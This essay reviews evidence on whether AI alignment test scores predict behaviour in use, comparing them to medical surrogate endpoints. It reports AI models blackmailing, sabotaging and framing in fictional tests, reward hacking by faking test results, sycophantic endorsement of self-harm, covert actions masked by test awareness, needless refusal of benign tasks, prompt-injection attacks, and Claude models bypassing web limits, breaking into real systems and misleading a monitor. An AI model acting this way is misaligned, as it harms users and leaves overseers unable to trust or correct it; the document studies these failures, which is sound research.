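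OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It says that improving the model on those tests led to safer behaviour in use, the kind of match recommended in the talk. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since the company gives no figures for the relationship. OpenAI also introduced a monitor that could halt the model mid-task, so some of the improvement in use may have come from the monitor rather than the training.

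## Has alignment training raised scores without improving conduct?

Alignment training has raised scores without improving conduct at least once in a product with hundreds of millions of users, and something similar has happened in several experiments. In some cases the improvement carried over only weakly to other situations, in others it didn't carry over at all, and in one the model behaved worse in use while its test results looked good. In most cases the separate measure of conduct was another test, because developers rarely publish counts of what their models do after release.

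### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

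*The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg example in which a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes the model endorsing harmful statements. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

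The update combined several training changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Adding this signal was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately, so the failure resembles a bad interaction between drugs that are safe on their own.

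OpenAI's automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good before release. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the users' response.

The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it relied partly on the same ratings as the training. If a model has learned to earn thumbs-ups by flattering people, it should do well in a test that counts thumbs-ups. OpenAI also admitted that it focused too much on short-term feedback. A reply that pleases someone today may encourage a bad decision next month, and neither the ratings nor the A/B test would have shown that.

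OpenAI has published no figures for the scores or the harm, so outsiders can't tell how much either changed. The update was still fairly clearly responsible. It reached all users on a Friday, OpenAI could see by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and the company responded by restoring the old version.

### Training on copies of the test

Experiments can show more precisely how far an improvement extends. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training Anthropic's Claude models to behave well in fictional dilemmas. In their three tests, a model had a strong goal and could pursue it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of attempts. Kutasov and colleagues separately measured a wider range of misbehaviour with an automated audit.

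They first tried the obvious remedy, which was to generate tens of thousands of scenarios much like the tests and train the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant had behaved well. This helped surprisingly little. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well worked much better. They then tried different material, in which a user faces a dilemma and asks the model for advice. In these conversations, the model is not in trouble itself and has no tools it could use to do harm.

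| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, showing good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies, showing good behaviour and the reasons for it | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

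(A token is a word or part of a word.)

The models in the last two rows have about the same test score, but they did not do equally well on the audit. Training on near-copies of the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit, while the model trained to give advice had the best overall result of those compared. The test score therefore fails something like the Prentice criterion, with the audit as the outcome, because knowing how a developer got a model to score 1% still helps predict its audit result. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on near-copies risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

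Anthropic had already trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios of this kind. Sonnet 4.5 almost never used blackmail in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which never had this training. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, but it supports the same conclusion.

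The same work provides some of the best evidence that alignment training can generalise. Anthropic has a written "constitution" that sets out how Claude should act and why. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about it and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories targeted the blackmail test, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, models kept the benefit of the constitution documents through later reinforcement learning and continued to improve.

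They also plotted several experimental models, each trained on a different mix of these documents. Models that gave better answers to open-ended questions about the constitution tended to blackmail less. This is close to a trial-level analysis, because each point is a separately trained model. But all the points come from one company and one type of training, and blackmail in a fictional scenario is still a test result. Anthropic calls evaluations like its automated audit "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

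### Chat tests and agent tasks

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 misbehaved because nearly all its safety training was ordinary chat without tools, so when it acted as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from general text, including stories about rebellious AIs. In one sabotage scenario, it misbehaved even more when the AI had a name other than Claude.

In an earlier Anthropic study, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found the same gap between chat and agent tasks. To create a problem for safety training to fix, they trained models on programming tasks that could be passed by cheating, for example by making a test program report success without running the tests. The models learned to earn rewards this way, which is called reward hacking. They also became misaligned more generally, misbehaving on tests unrelated to cheating at programming. The researchers then gave the models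 ordinary safety training, using reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat-like prompts.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises a result in which alignment training reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model acted as an agent. Even in the worst case, the training helped with agent tasks, but a developer who looked only at the chat tests would have thought the problem solved. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which also discusses this result, cites a study of 750 tasks in which the design of the software around a model affected safety more than the choice of model did.

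Dubiński and colleagues tested how specific the remaining trigger can be. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when someone complained of being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was on a fishing trip.

In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, which others had proposed as a way to prevent misalignment. On standard questions, under 0.4% of the model's answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. But when the researchers told the model to format its answers like code, the rate was 25%. Cutting the share of insecure code to 20% lowered this only to 22.3%. A developer using only the standard questions would have seen almost no problem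 with either mixture.

Safety training after the insecure code worked much better than mixing. After 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, and 0.41% were misaligned when it had to format its answers like code. Dubiński and colleagues stress that this is ten times the rate on standard questions, but it is still very low, and I would count the result mostly as a success for safety training. The fault nearly disappeared, unlike some backdoors that other researchers deliberately built, which survived safety training.

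The misalignment that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried to fix may also depend on how they produced it. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with openly available models. The models often learned to cheat but did not consistently become misaligned. One of the worst models had an average misalignment rate of 12.8%, mostly because it framed a colleague in 65% of attempts on a single test.

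In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov didn't teach their models ways to cheat beforehand. The models discovered many on their own, and one often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so, but they showed essentially no other misalignment. Both studies examine the cause of the misalignment rather than its treatment, so they don't test whether safety training in chat carries over to agent tasks.

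### Covert actions and awareness of being tested

Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The models learned to reason from written principles before acting. For OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test.

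Schoen and colleagues also found that reasoning about being tested made models take fewer covert actions. Some of the fall may therefore be a response to the test, and that part would shrink or vanish in ordinary use.

Suppose that o3 took covert actions 13% of the time when it did not suspect a test, and never when it suspected one. For awareness alone to bring the overall rate down to 0.4%, the trained model would have to recognise 97% of the tests. If it recognised only a third of them, awareness could account for about a third of the fall, and training would have to account for the rest.

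How often a model recognises a test is hard to measure. A model may suspect a test without mentioning it, and researchers who can see only its outputs would miss this. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six openly available models a set of questions designed to test honesty, and had another AI judge whether each response showed awareness of being tested. Depending on the model, between 0.2% and 6.1% of responses showed any sign of it.

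They also compared versions of the Olmo 3 models from successive stages of training. In the larger model, the share of responses with any sign of awareness of being tested rose from 0.9% before alignment training to 6.1% at the end, but nearly all the later cases were weak or ambiguous. Clear cases fell from about 0.5% of responses to 0.1%, or from roughly 16 to 4 out of 3,000. This is decent evidence that models hint more often after training that they are being tested, but not that they say so outright more often.

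Souly and colleagues looked for similar signs in an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 and found that it did not often say it was convinced it was in a safety evaluation. It expressed more certainty on tasks about safety research and when it answered without reasoning first. The second result is a reason for caution about relying on written reasoning to detect awareness.

Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to judge the alignment of a leading model because references to being tested appeared so often in the model's output that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

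### Does safety training last?

Developers often train a model further after alignment training to make it more useful, and several studies of chat models have found that this can erode safety. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, expected the same in agents but found that most of the safety improvement lasted.

He used a benchmark of 144 simulated tasks that an agent can complete in a safe or an unsafe way. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without giving the new dose. Before the safety training, one model guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record. Afterwards, it asked the user for the dose.

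Plaut trained four small models on half of the tasks and tested them on the other half. Different AI graders supplied the training scores and the test scores, so a model could not succeed just by learning one grader's habits. To measure how much of the safety training survived later training for helpfulness, he calculated

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

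A value of 1 means that the helpfulness training did no damage to safety, and 0 means that it undid the safety training completely. The values averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.64 to 1.05 across models and training settings. When he reversed the order, the safety training removed almost all of the gain in helpfulness.

This is good evidence that safety training can last, but weaker evidence that it generalises, because the training and test tasks came from the same benchmark. Plaut also could not rule out that his helpfulness training was ineffective. Across all the training runs, gains in safety were correlated with losses in helpfulness (R² = 0.77), and no run produced a model that was very good at both. On this benchmark, a model that refuses every request usually gets full marks for safety.

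His four starting models are another example of poor transfer from chat. Their developers had already given them safety training, but they scored badly on safety as agents, as did the other 15 openly available models he tested. They usually acted at the first opportunity instead of finding out what the user needed.

This gap seems fairly easy to narrow. Kutasov and colleagues took existing chat exercises in which a user makes a harmful request, and added tool descriptions and more varied instructions. The model never needed the tools, but the change produced a small but significant improvement on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. Developers can therefore probably fix many failures of transfer by making the training more varied, at least when they know which failures to look for. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, points out that the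 faults found so far have been easy to detect, so removing them gives little evidence about faults that models hide well.

### Can safety training make an agent less safe?

In the experiments described so far, training helped less than its scores suggested. In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) go further and claim that safety training can make an agent less safe. They study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. In their opening example, a document asks an agent to demonstrate a feature by deleting a user's account. The original model refuses, but the model trained to resist prompt injection obeys, as it does in 78% of such attacks.

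The data for this example come from an experiment in *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026), which used small models and three training methods: StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign.

| Original model | Defence training | Attacks refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 82.7% | 0.0% |
| | StruQ | 37.4% | 70.5% |
| | SecAlign | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 79.6% | 0.6% |
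| | Meta SecAlign | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 12.8% | 0.0% |
| | StruQ | 18.0% | 54.5% |
| | SecAlign | 6.6% | 36.1% |

The choice of attacks explains at least part of the defences' terrible results. Li and Zhao designed the test set to include attacks that the original model refuses and the trained model carries out. A drug trial that deliberately included patients known to have done badly on the drug would also make the drug look harmful. Some of the attacks are not prompt injections. In one, a user claims to need realistic dialogue for a novel about hacking, which is not the kind of attack these defences were meant to deal with.

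The 78% figure matches the success rate of social engineering attacks against Llama 3 with StruQ. The same kind of attack succeeded 22% of the time against the original model, which therefore did much better but did not always refuse. Resistance fell much less with Meta's own version of the defence than with the other two, and Mistral with StruQ refused slightly more attacks than it did without StruQ.

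Their evidence that the training damaged the agents' competence is much stronger, because it comes from an existing benchmark of 97 harmless tasks. SecAlign made Llama 3 refuse to take even the first step in 47% of the tasks, before it had read anything that could contain an attack. StruQ made it produce unusable commands in 69%. Mistral completed about half of the tasks before training with SecAlign and 1% afterwards. The damage depends on the method, however, as completion hardly changed with Meta's version, at 85.6% compared with 86.6% for the original Llama 3 model.

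*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* goes further, arguing that no training of this type can make an agent's actions safe. Whether deleting an account is acceptable depends on what the user has authorised, and Li and Zhao say the text the model reads doesn't include this information. They want separate software to check each action against a list of permissions. This is a sensible precaution, but they overstate the case for giving up on training. Instructions often tell an agent what it may do, and it can discover other limits as it works.

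Newer models also seem to use this information. *AgentBoundary* (2026) tested agents on tasks that looked routine but were forbidden, and GPT-5.5 behaved safely on 99.5% of them. It completed only 28.7% of the tasks that looked risky but were permitted. A test that counted only unsafe actions would give this model a nearly perfect score, even though it failed to complete most of the risky-looking work its users had authorised.

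Training against prompt injection has improved as well. *SecPO* (2026) describes a new method applied to a model with 27 billion parameters. On an agent benchmark, the strongest available attack succeeded 8.8% of the time against this model, compared with 78.8% against a model trained with Meta SecAlign. The two defences started from different models, so the gap does not measure the benefit of the new training alone. But such a low success rate is hard to reconcile with the view that this kind of training must fail.

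Dubiński and colleagues found a subtler way for a mitigation to backfire. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that makes bad behaviour seem acceptable, so that the model is less likely to learn the behaviour as part of its general character. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that the technique reduced misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has used it in training Claude.

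Dubiński and colleagues tried the technique on GPT-4.1, using training data in which some answers matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same format as those answers. With inoculation, most of the trained models did so no more than 1% of the time, but when the instruction from training appeared again, they did so nearly 100% of the time.

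The reversal is striking, but its practical importance is less clear. On broader questions, 11% of answers were misaligned without inoculation. With inoculation, the rate was 6% normally and 13% when the instruction was present. Assuming the uninoculated model's rate stayed at 11% regardless of the instructions, the inoculated model would be worse overall only if more than about 70% of conversations contained the instruction. The technique would therefore probably help in ordinary use, but an attacker who knew the instruction could use it to bring the behaviour back.

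### Which medical failures do these cases resemble?

The four ways in which a medical surrogate can mislead fit some of these cases better than others.

| Training | Did the improvement carry over? | Closest medical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | No, conduct in use got worse | The marker tracks the outcome but does not cause it |
| Claude, near-copies of the tests | No detectable transfer to the audit | The treatment blocks only one of several routes to harm |
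| Claude, ethical advice | Yes, to the audit | The marker misses part of the benefit |
| Chat safety training after reward hacking | Weakly, to agent tasks | The treatment blocks only one of several routes to harm |
| Training against covert actions | Unknown, because of evaluation awareness | None |
| StruQ and SecAlign | No, the agents lost competence, and most refused fewer of the selected attacks | Off-target effects |

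In the experiments, the most common failure is that training mainly corrects misbehaviour in situations resembling the test, though a model can misbehave in many others. This resembles the whooping cough vaccine that produced plenty of the antibodies researchers measured but prevented fewer cases. The result is disappointing but not harmful, and developers can often improve on it with more varied training.

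Training on ethical advice is a mild case of a marker failing to show a benefit. On the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests, it did no better than training on the largest set of near-copies, though it needed less data. A developer who ran only those tests would have had no safety reason to prefer it.

Training against covert actions doesn't fit any of the four patterns. If part of the improvement comes from models recognising that they are being tested, Volkswagen's emissions software, which detected tests and lowered emissions during them, is a closer precedent than any of the drugs.

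Only the GPT-4o update comes close to a surrogate paradox in actual use. Users seemed to like the new model, and their approval usually goes with better replies, but the replies got worse. OpenAI has given no numbers for any of the three, whereas the CAST investigators could count the deaths in both groups. OpenAI could have produced a similar count, because its A/B test had already given the old and new models to different users at the same time. It needed to compare how often each model endorsed something harmful, as well as which one users preferred.

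## Do test results predict what AI systems do in use?

Tests that closely resemble real use can predict common and fairly mild faults reasonably well. There is very little evidence on whether tests predict rare and severe misconduct, because researchers have few outcomes to compare with the scores. The clearest account of what such a comparison requires comes from commercial software, where a company can often measure the outcome within weeks.

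### Four kinds of validity

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, by Mårten Schultzberg of Spotify, examines when a company can release a change to a language-model product based on a test score, without first trying it on users. The running example is an AI agent that answers customer support requests. The test score is the share of replies that an AI grader marks as correctly resolving the request. The outcome is the share of customers whose problem is solved without a transfer to a human or another request within seven days.

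People who call a test valid may be making any of four claims.

| Claim | What it concerns | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output-level validity | Individual replies | The grader and human raters agree on which replies are good |
| Cross-system validity | Whole models | The test ranks models in the same order as people do |
| Unit-level validity | Users within one experiment | A user's score accounts for the effect of the change on that user |
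| Trial-level validity | Changes to the product | Effects on the score have predicted effects on users across many past changes |

Only trial-level validity, which Schultzberg takes from the statistics of drug trials, justifies releasing a change because its score went up. Even if the grader agrees with human raters about every reply, a new version could raise the score by writing longer and more complete replies, which the raters also prefer, while customers stop reading halfway and write in again. Perfect agreement shows only that the grader is a good substitute for the raters, whose preferences can differ from what helps customers.

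Unit-level validity is the individual-level idea behind the Prentice criterion. Companies usually can't check it for a language model, because the score comes from test questions and the outcome comes from customers. Even if they could, finding it would not establish trial-level validity. Schultzberg proves that neither implies the other by constructing an example of each without the other.

In one example, every change to the product raises the score, and within each change the score fully accounts for the effect on users. But a higher score leads to better outcomes in half of the changes and worse outcomes in the other half. Unit-level validity holds perfectly, yet a company that sees the score rise can't tell whether the change helped. In the other example, each change has the same average effect on the score as on users, but an individual user's score is a noisy reading. The Prentice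 criterion fails for every change, even though the score predicts the effect of each one.

### How noise hides a real link

A company can estimate the trial-level link from past changes if it measured their effects on both the test score and users. It can measure the effect on users in an A/B test, which randomly gives some people the new version and others the old one. Chance error in both measurements makes a good test look worse than it is.

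In Schultzberg's example, the true R² is 0.6. The true effects on the score have a variance of 4 (in squared percentage points), and measurement error adds 1, so 4/5 of the variation the company sees is real. The true effects on users are much smaller, with a variance of 0.09. A typical A/B test adds another 0.09 of error, so only half of that variation is real. The R² that the company calculates will therefore be about

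0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A manager who saw an R² of 0.24 might abandon a useful test. Subtracting the known error variances before calculating R² corrects for the measurement error. Schultzberg simulated companies with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5, and as much error as real variation in both measurements. The uncorrected estimates averaged about 0.13 and the corrected ones about 0.53, though a single corrected estimate was typically off by 0.17.

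The correction assumes the two errors are unrelated. If a company calculates the score and the outcome from the same conversations, an unusually easy batch of requests will improve both. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the estimate for a true R² of 0.6 is 0.86.

Safety researchers would find this harder because they have only a handful of comparable models instead of 200 past changes, and harmful replies are so rare that each measured rate is noisy. A weak correlation between safety scores and behaviour in use would therefore be poor evidence that the scores were useless.

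### Ship, test or kill

A company that knows how test scores relate to benefits for users can use the scores to decide which changes to release. It first chooses the largest acceptable risk of releasing a change that doesn't help users, such as 10%. If the score rises enough to bring the risk below 10%, the company releases the change. If the score falls so far that the change has less than a 10% chance of helping, the company drops it. It runs an A/B test on anything in between. The cutoff for release is a version of the surrogate threshold effect from drug trials.

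The rule's value depends on the strength of the link. These are Schultzberg's results for the support agent, assuming a 10% risk limit and perfect knowledge of the link.

| True R² | Score gain needed to ship | Changes shipped | Changes killed | Changes sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

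Even with an R² of 0.9, higher than that of disease-free survival in breast cancer, the test settles fewer than half of the decisions, because most changes have small effects and it is hard to be confident that a small one is positive.

The rule also requires the next change to resemble the past ones. Mixing different kinds of change can create a correlation that doesn't exist within any one kind. Suppose switching to a new model usually raises both the score and the outcome, while rewriting the instructions usually lowers both. The two measures will be correlated across all the changes, even if the change in score doesn't predict the change in outcome within either kind. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the R² is zero within each of two groups and 0.81 when the company pools them.

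The same could easily happen with safety scores. If each generation of models scores higher and also behaves better for unrelated reasons, scores and behaviour will correlate strongly across generations, but that correlation will be a poor guide to how another round of training to raise the score would affect behaviour.

### A grader that misjudges one version

More test questions reduce chance error, but they don't correct for a grader that treats two versions differently. Suppose the old support agent gives good replies to 63% of requests and the new one to 65%. The grader recognises 95% of bad replies from either agent, but it recognises 90% of the old agent's good replies and only 87% of the new agent's, perhaps because their style is less familiar. The old agent then scores 58.55% and the new one 58.30%, so a real improvement of 2 points looks like a loss of 0.25 points. A larger test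 would make the company more certain that the new agent is worse.

If the grader were equally inaccurate for both agents, the improvement would shrink to 1.7 points but not reverse. Schultzberg recommends having people label replies from both agents so that the company can estimate the grader's accuracy on each. One known cause of uneven grading is that language models tend to favour their own writing.

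Alignment training seems especially likely to cause this problem, because it changes how a model writes. Suppose two versions of a model each give harmful replies to 4% of test prompts, but the newer one words them more politely. If the grader catches 90% of the older model's harmful replies and 60% of the newer one's, the measured rate will fall from 3.6% to 2.4%. The developer would report that training had cut harmful replies by a third, when it had changed only their wording.

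### Why the link needs random audits

Once a company starts using the rule, it measures effects on users only for changes with middling scores, so it stops collecting the evidence that justified the rule. If large score gains stop helping users, perhaps because engineers have learned to optimise for the grader's score, the results of the remaining A/B tests can stay the same.

Schultzberg simulated a breakdown of this kind. The simulated company kept shipping about 19 of every 150 changes, and 31% of those did not benefit users, although the rule was supposed to keep that share below 10%. A statistical monitor of the remaining A/B tests detected the breakdown in only 1.7% of the simulations. Running A/B tests on a random 40% of the changes that the company would otherwise have shipped on their scores alone detected it in 96%, typically after three or four rounds of decisions.

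A company has to choose which changes to audit at random, because if it audits only the ones it already doubts, it learns little about the ones it trusts. AI developers could do something similar by keeping a random group of users on the old model after a release. But they can't audit models that failed safety tests this way, because nobody would release a random sample of them to find out whether they were really dangerous.

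### The Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg tested the method on 183 experiments from Upworthy, a website that showed different headlines for the same article to different readers and counted clicks. An AI grader scored each headline from 0 to 100 for how clearly it described what readers would get. After correction for noise, the R² between effects on this score and effects on clicks was 0.023. Under the rule, a new headline would have needed a gain of 134 points to ship without an A/B test. Since the largest possible gain was 100 points, every headline had to be tested.

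These product data have no direct bearing on safety. The result is also unsurprising, since a headline that gives away the point may well attract fewer clicks. But noise can't explain the weak relationship between the two measurements, because both were fairly precise. The example mainly shows that the rule fails safely, since a company that follows it with an irrelevant score will keep running experiments.

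### Forecasts from real conversations

The closest equivalent for safety is OpenAI's method of replaying recent conversations with an unreleased model to forecast how often it will misbehave once released. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including prohibited sexual content and deception about tool use, in successive releases of GPT-5 models. The forecast rates were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rates, and the two had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and release.

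That figure is less impressive than it looks because some faults are always much more common than others, so assuming that each fault would keep its old rate would also give a high correlation. Williams and colleagues had preregistered a prediction that their replay method would beat this assumption for GPT-5.4, but it did not (p = 0.66). Replay gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 faults, and the assumption did better for the other 9.

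Predicting whether a fault will become more or less common is harder and more useful, and it is also closer to trial-level validity. Among faults whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the replay correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. For the kinds of prohibited content that OpenAI's usual tests also cover, the replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual tests.

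The conventional safety tests use difficult prompts that had drawn bad replies from earlier models, and they predicted changes in use barely better than chance, at 54%. The comparison covers at most a few dozen cases, so the true figure could be much higher. The tests are also meant to show how a model copes with unusually hard cases. Still, this discouraging result is some of the most direct evidence available on whether such tests predict changes in use.

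The evidence for the replay method also has a weakness, because the same AI graders scored both the replayed and the real conversations. OpenAI had validated the graders, but if they miss some kind of deception, they will miss it in both sets, and the forecast will look accurate.

*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided a shared grader by using an outcome that the graders never saw. The researchers gave AI agents 158 software bugs and asked them to write a test that would detect each one. AI graders then rated the agents' work in 1,255 attempts. The outcome was whether the test failed on the faulty code, passed once the researchers applied the real fix, and was unaffected by an unrelated change. Only 16.6% of attempts succeeded.

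The researchers asked whether the ratings added to what a developer would already know, such as whether the test ran and how much computing it used. Ratings from four smaller graders added nothing detectable. Ratings from the largest raised the chance of ranking a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure by about 5 percentage points, but simple counts of the agent's actions could provide most of that gain. These results concern individual programming attempts, so they don't show whether safety scores work, but they do suggest that a plausible-looking score may add very little to what a developer already knows.

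Even a perfect forecast would go out of date, because people change how they use a model. Williams and colleagues found that the typical fault varied more within a single release than from one release to the next. OpenAI's adjustments after release may explain some of the variation within releases.

Their method is also harder to apply to agents, which use tools that can alter files or send messages. Letting an unreleased model use the real tools could cause the harm that the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used another model to simulate the tools' responses. At first, an AI judge that compared real and simulated records misidentified the simulated record as the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model had access to the original record, the code, past tool responses and read-only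 versions of online services.

Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. Williams and colleagues replayed public conversations from 2023 and 2024, and about 64% of the time the results correctly predicted which of two models would behave better.

### Incidents on real websites

Developers have also begun to publish reports of what their models have done to real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended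 actions on US government websites* (2026) gives the example of Claude Haiku 4.5 contacting a police department to say it might have information about a homicide.

Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact. They are valuable evidence because the websites were real, but examples can't establish how often a model does something without a count of the occasions when it could have done it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and lacked the safeguards that Anthropic adds to models on general release. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate for this exercise could plausibly be between 11% and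 35%.

Another set of tests produced a rate thousands of times lower. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic found three of the incidents, involving six runs, among about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought the model could have reached the internet, or about 1 run in 23,500. Most of those runs may have given the model no reason to leave the exercise, so neither this rate nor the higher one is a general rate of misconduct.

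Anthropic says its testing before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. Part of what happened resembles a decision to release a model based on a test score. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible and one without. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. Under Schultzberg's rule, a difference this small would have required an experiment that measured outcomes, but Anthropic had no safe way to run one for break-ins.

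After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulation of them. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. This suggests that the newer models are safer, but it is unclear what the rates mean for real use. An automated auditor was trying to provoke misconduct, and the models did serious harm only when they had described the situation as fake in some way, and it was fake. The rates also don't fully match the real incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company in four runs, but its rate in the simulation was 22%, lower than either newer model's.

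The investigation also found a real example of uneven grading. Anthropic checked whether one of its monitors, an AI system that reads transcripts for sabotage and recklessness, would have caught the incidents. The monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the figure for Mythos 5 rose to about 50%. Mythos 5 would have looked much safer than Opus 4.7 if the two were compared by their flags, yet Anthropic considers Mythos 5's incident the most worrying.

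*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This is a sensible precaution, but it removes an accidental source of evidence about how Claude treats real websites.

### Outcomes that nobody can count

Researchers can count a fault that occurs a few times in every 100,000 replies, and they can check forecasts of it within weeks of a release. Some failures are too rare to appear in a replay, and checking whether training reduces them takes far more data. If a round of training halved a failure's rate from 2 to 1 in 10 million conversations, a developer would need over 200 million conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. That comparison would add only one point to a trial-level plot, which needs many. If the failure were catastrophic,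 nobody would let it keep happening in order to measure its rate.

Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting for the skewed sample. This could help a great deal with known dangers, but it works less well when a new model has new abilities, because old conversations may not contain the situations where those abilities become dangerous.

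Nobody has therefore validated the most important inference, that a good safety score means a low risk of catastrophe. Developers can try to estimate that risk by counting milder misconduct of the same kind. This worked in one respect for Anthropic, which had already seen milder forms of the recklessness and biased reasoning behind the break-ins and so knew what kind of problem to look for.

However, the frequency of the mild form was a poor guide to the frequency of the severe one. Anthropic measured how often five models argued their way around a rule during training. Late in training, Mythos 5 did so in 2.0% of episodes, the lowest rate of the five, and Mythos 5.1 in 2.5%. The comparison is rough because the models trained on different mixtures of tasks. But in the simulated break-ins, Mythos 5 did serious harm about two and a half times as often as Mythos 5.1.

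## Does knowing the mechanism make a surrogate more trustworthy?

When outcomes are too rare to count, researchers can still study how a treatment works. A doctor who knows how a drug prevents strokes has some reason to prescribe it to kinds of patients that no trial included. Similarly, a developer who knew what alignment training had changed inside a model would have some reason to trust the model in situations that no test covered. Medicine has long used this kind of reasoning. It has helped doctors judge where a result applies, but it has also made them confident in treatments that turned out to be useless or deadly.

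### The Russo–Williamson thesis

The philosophers Russo and Williamson make the best-known case for mechanism in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007). They argue that causal claims in medicine rest on two kinds of evidence. Evidence of difference-making shows that the outcome changes with the treatment, and usually comes from comparing people who received the treatment with people who didn't. Evidence of mechanism shows how the treatment could bring about the outcome. Without a mechanism, a correlation may not be causal. For example, places with more storks can have higher birth rates, even though storks don't cause births.

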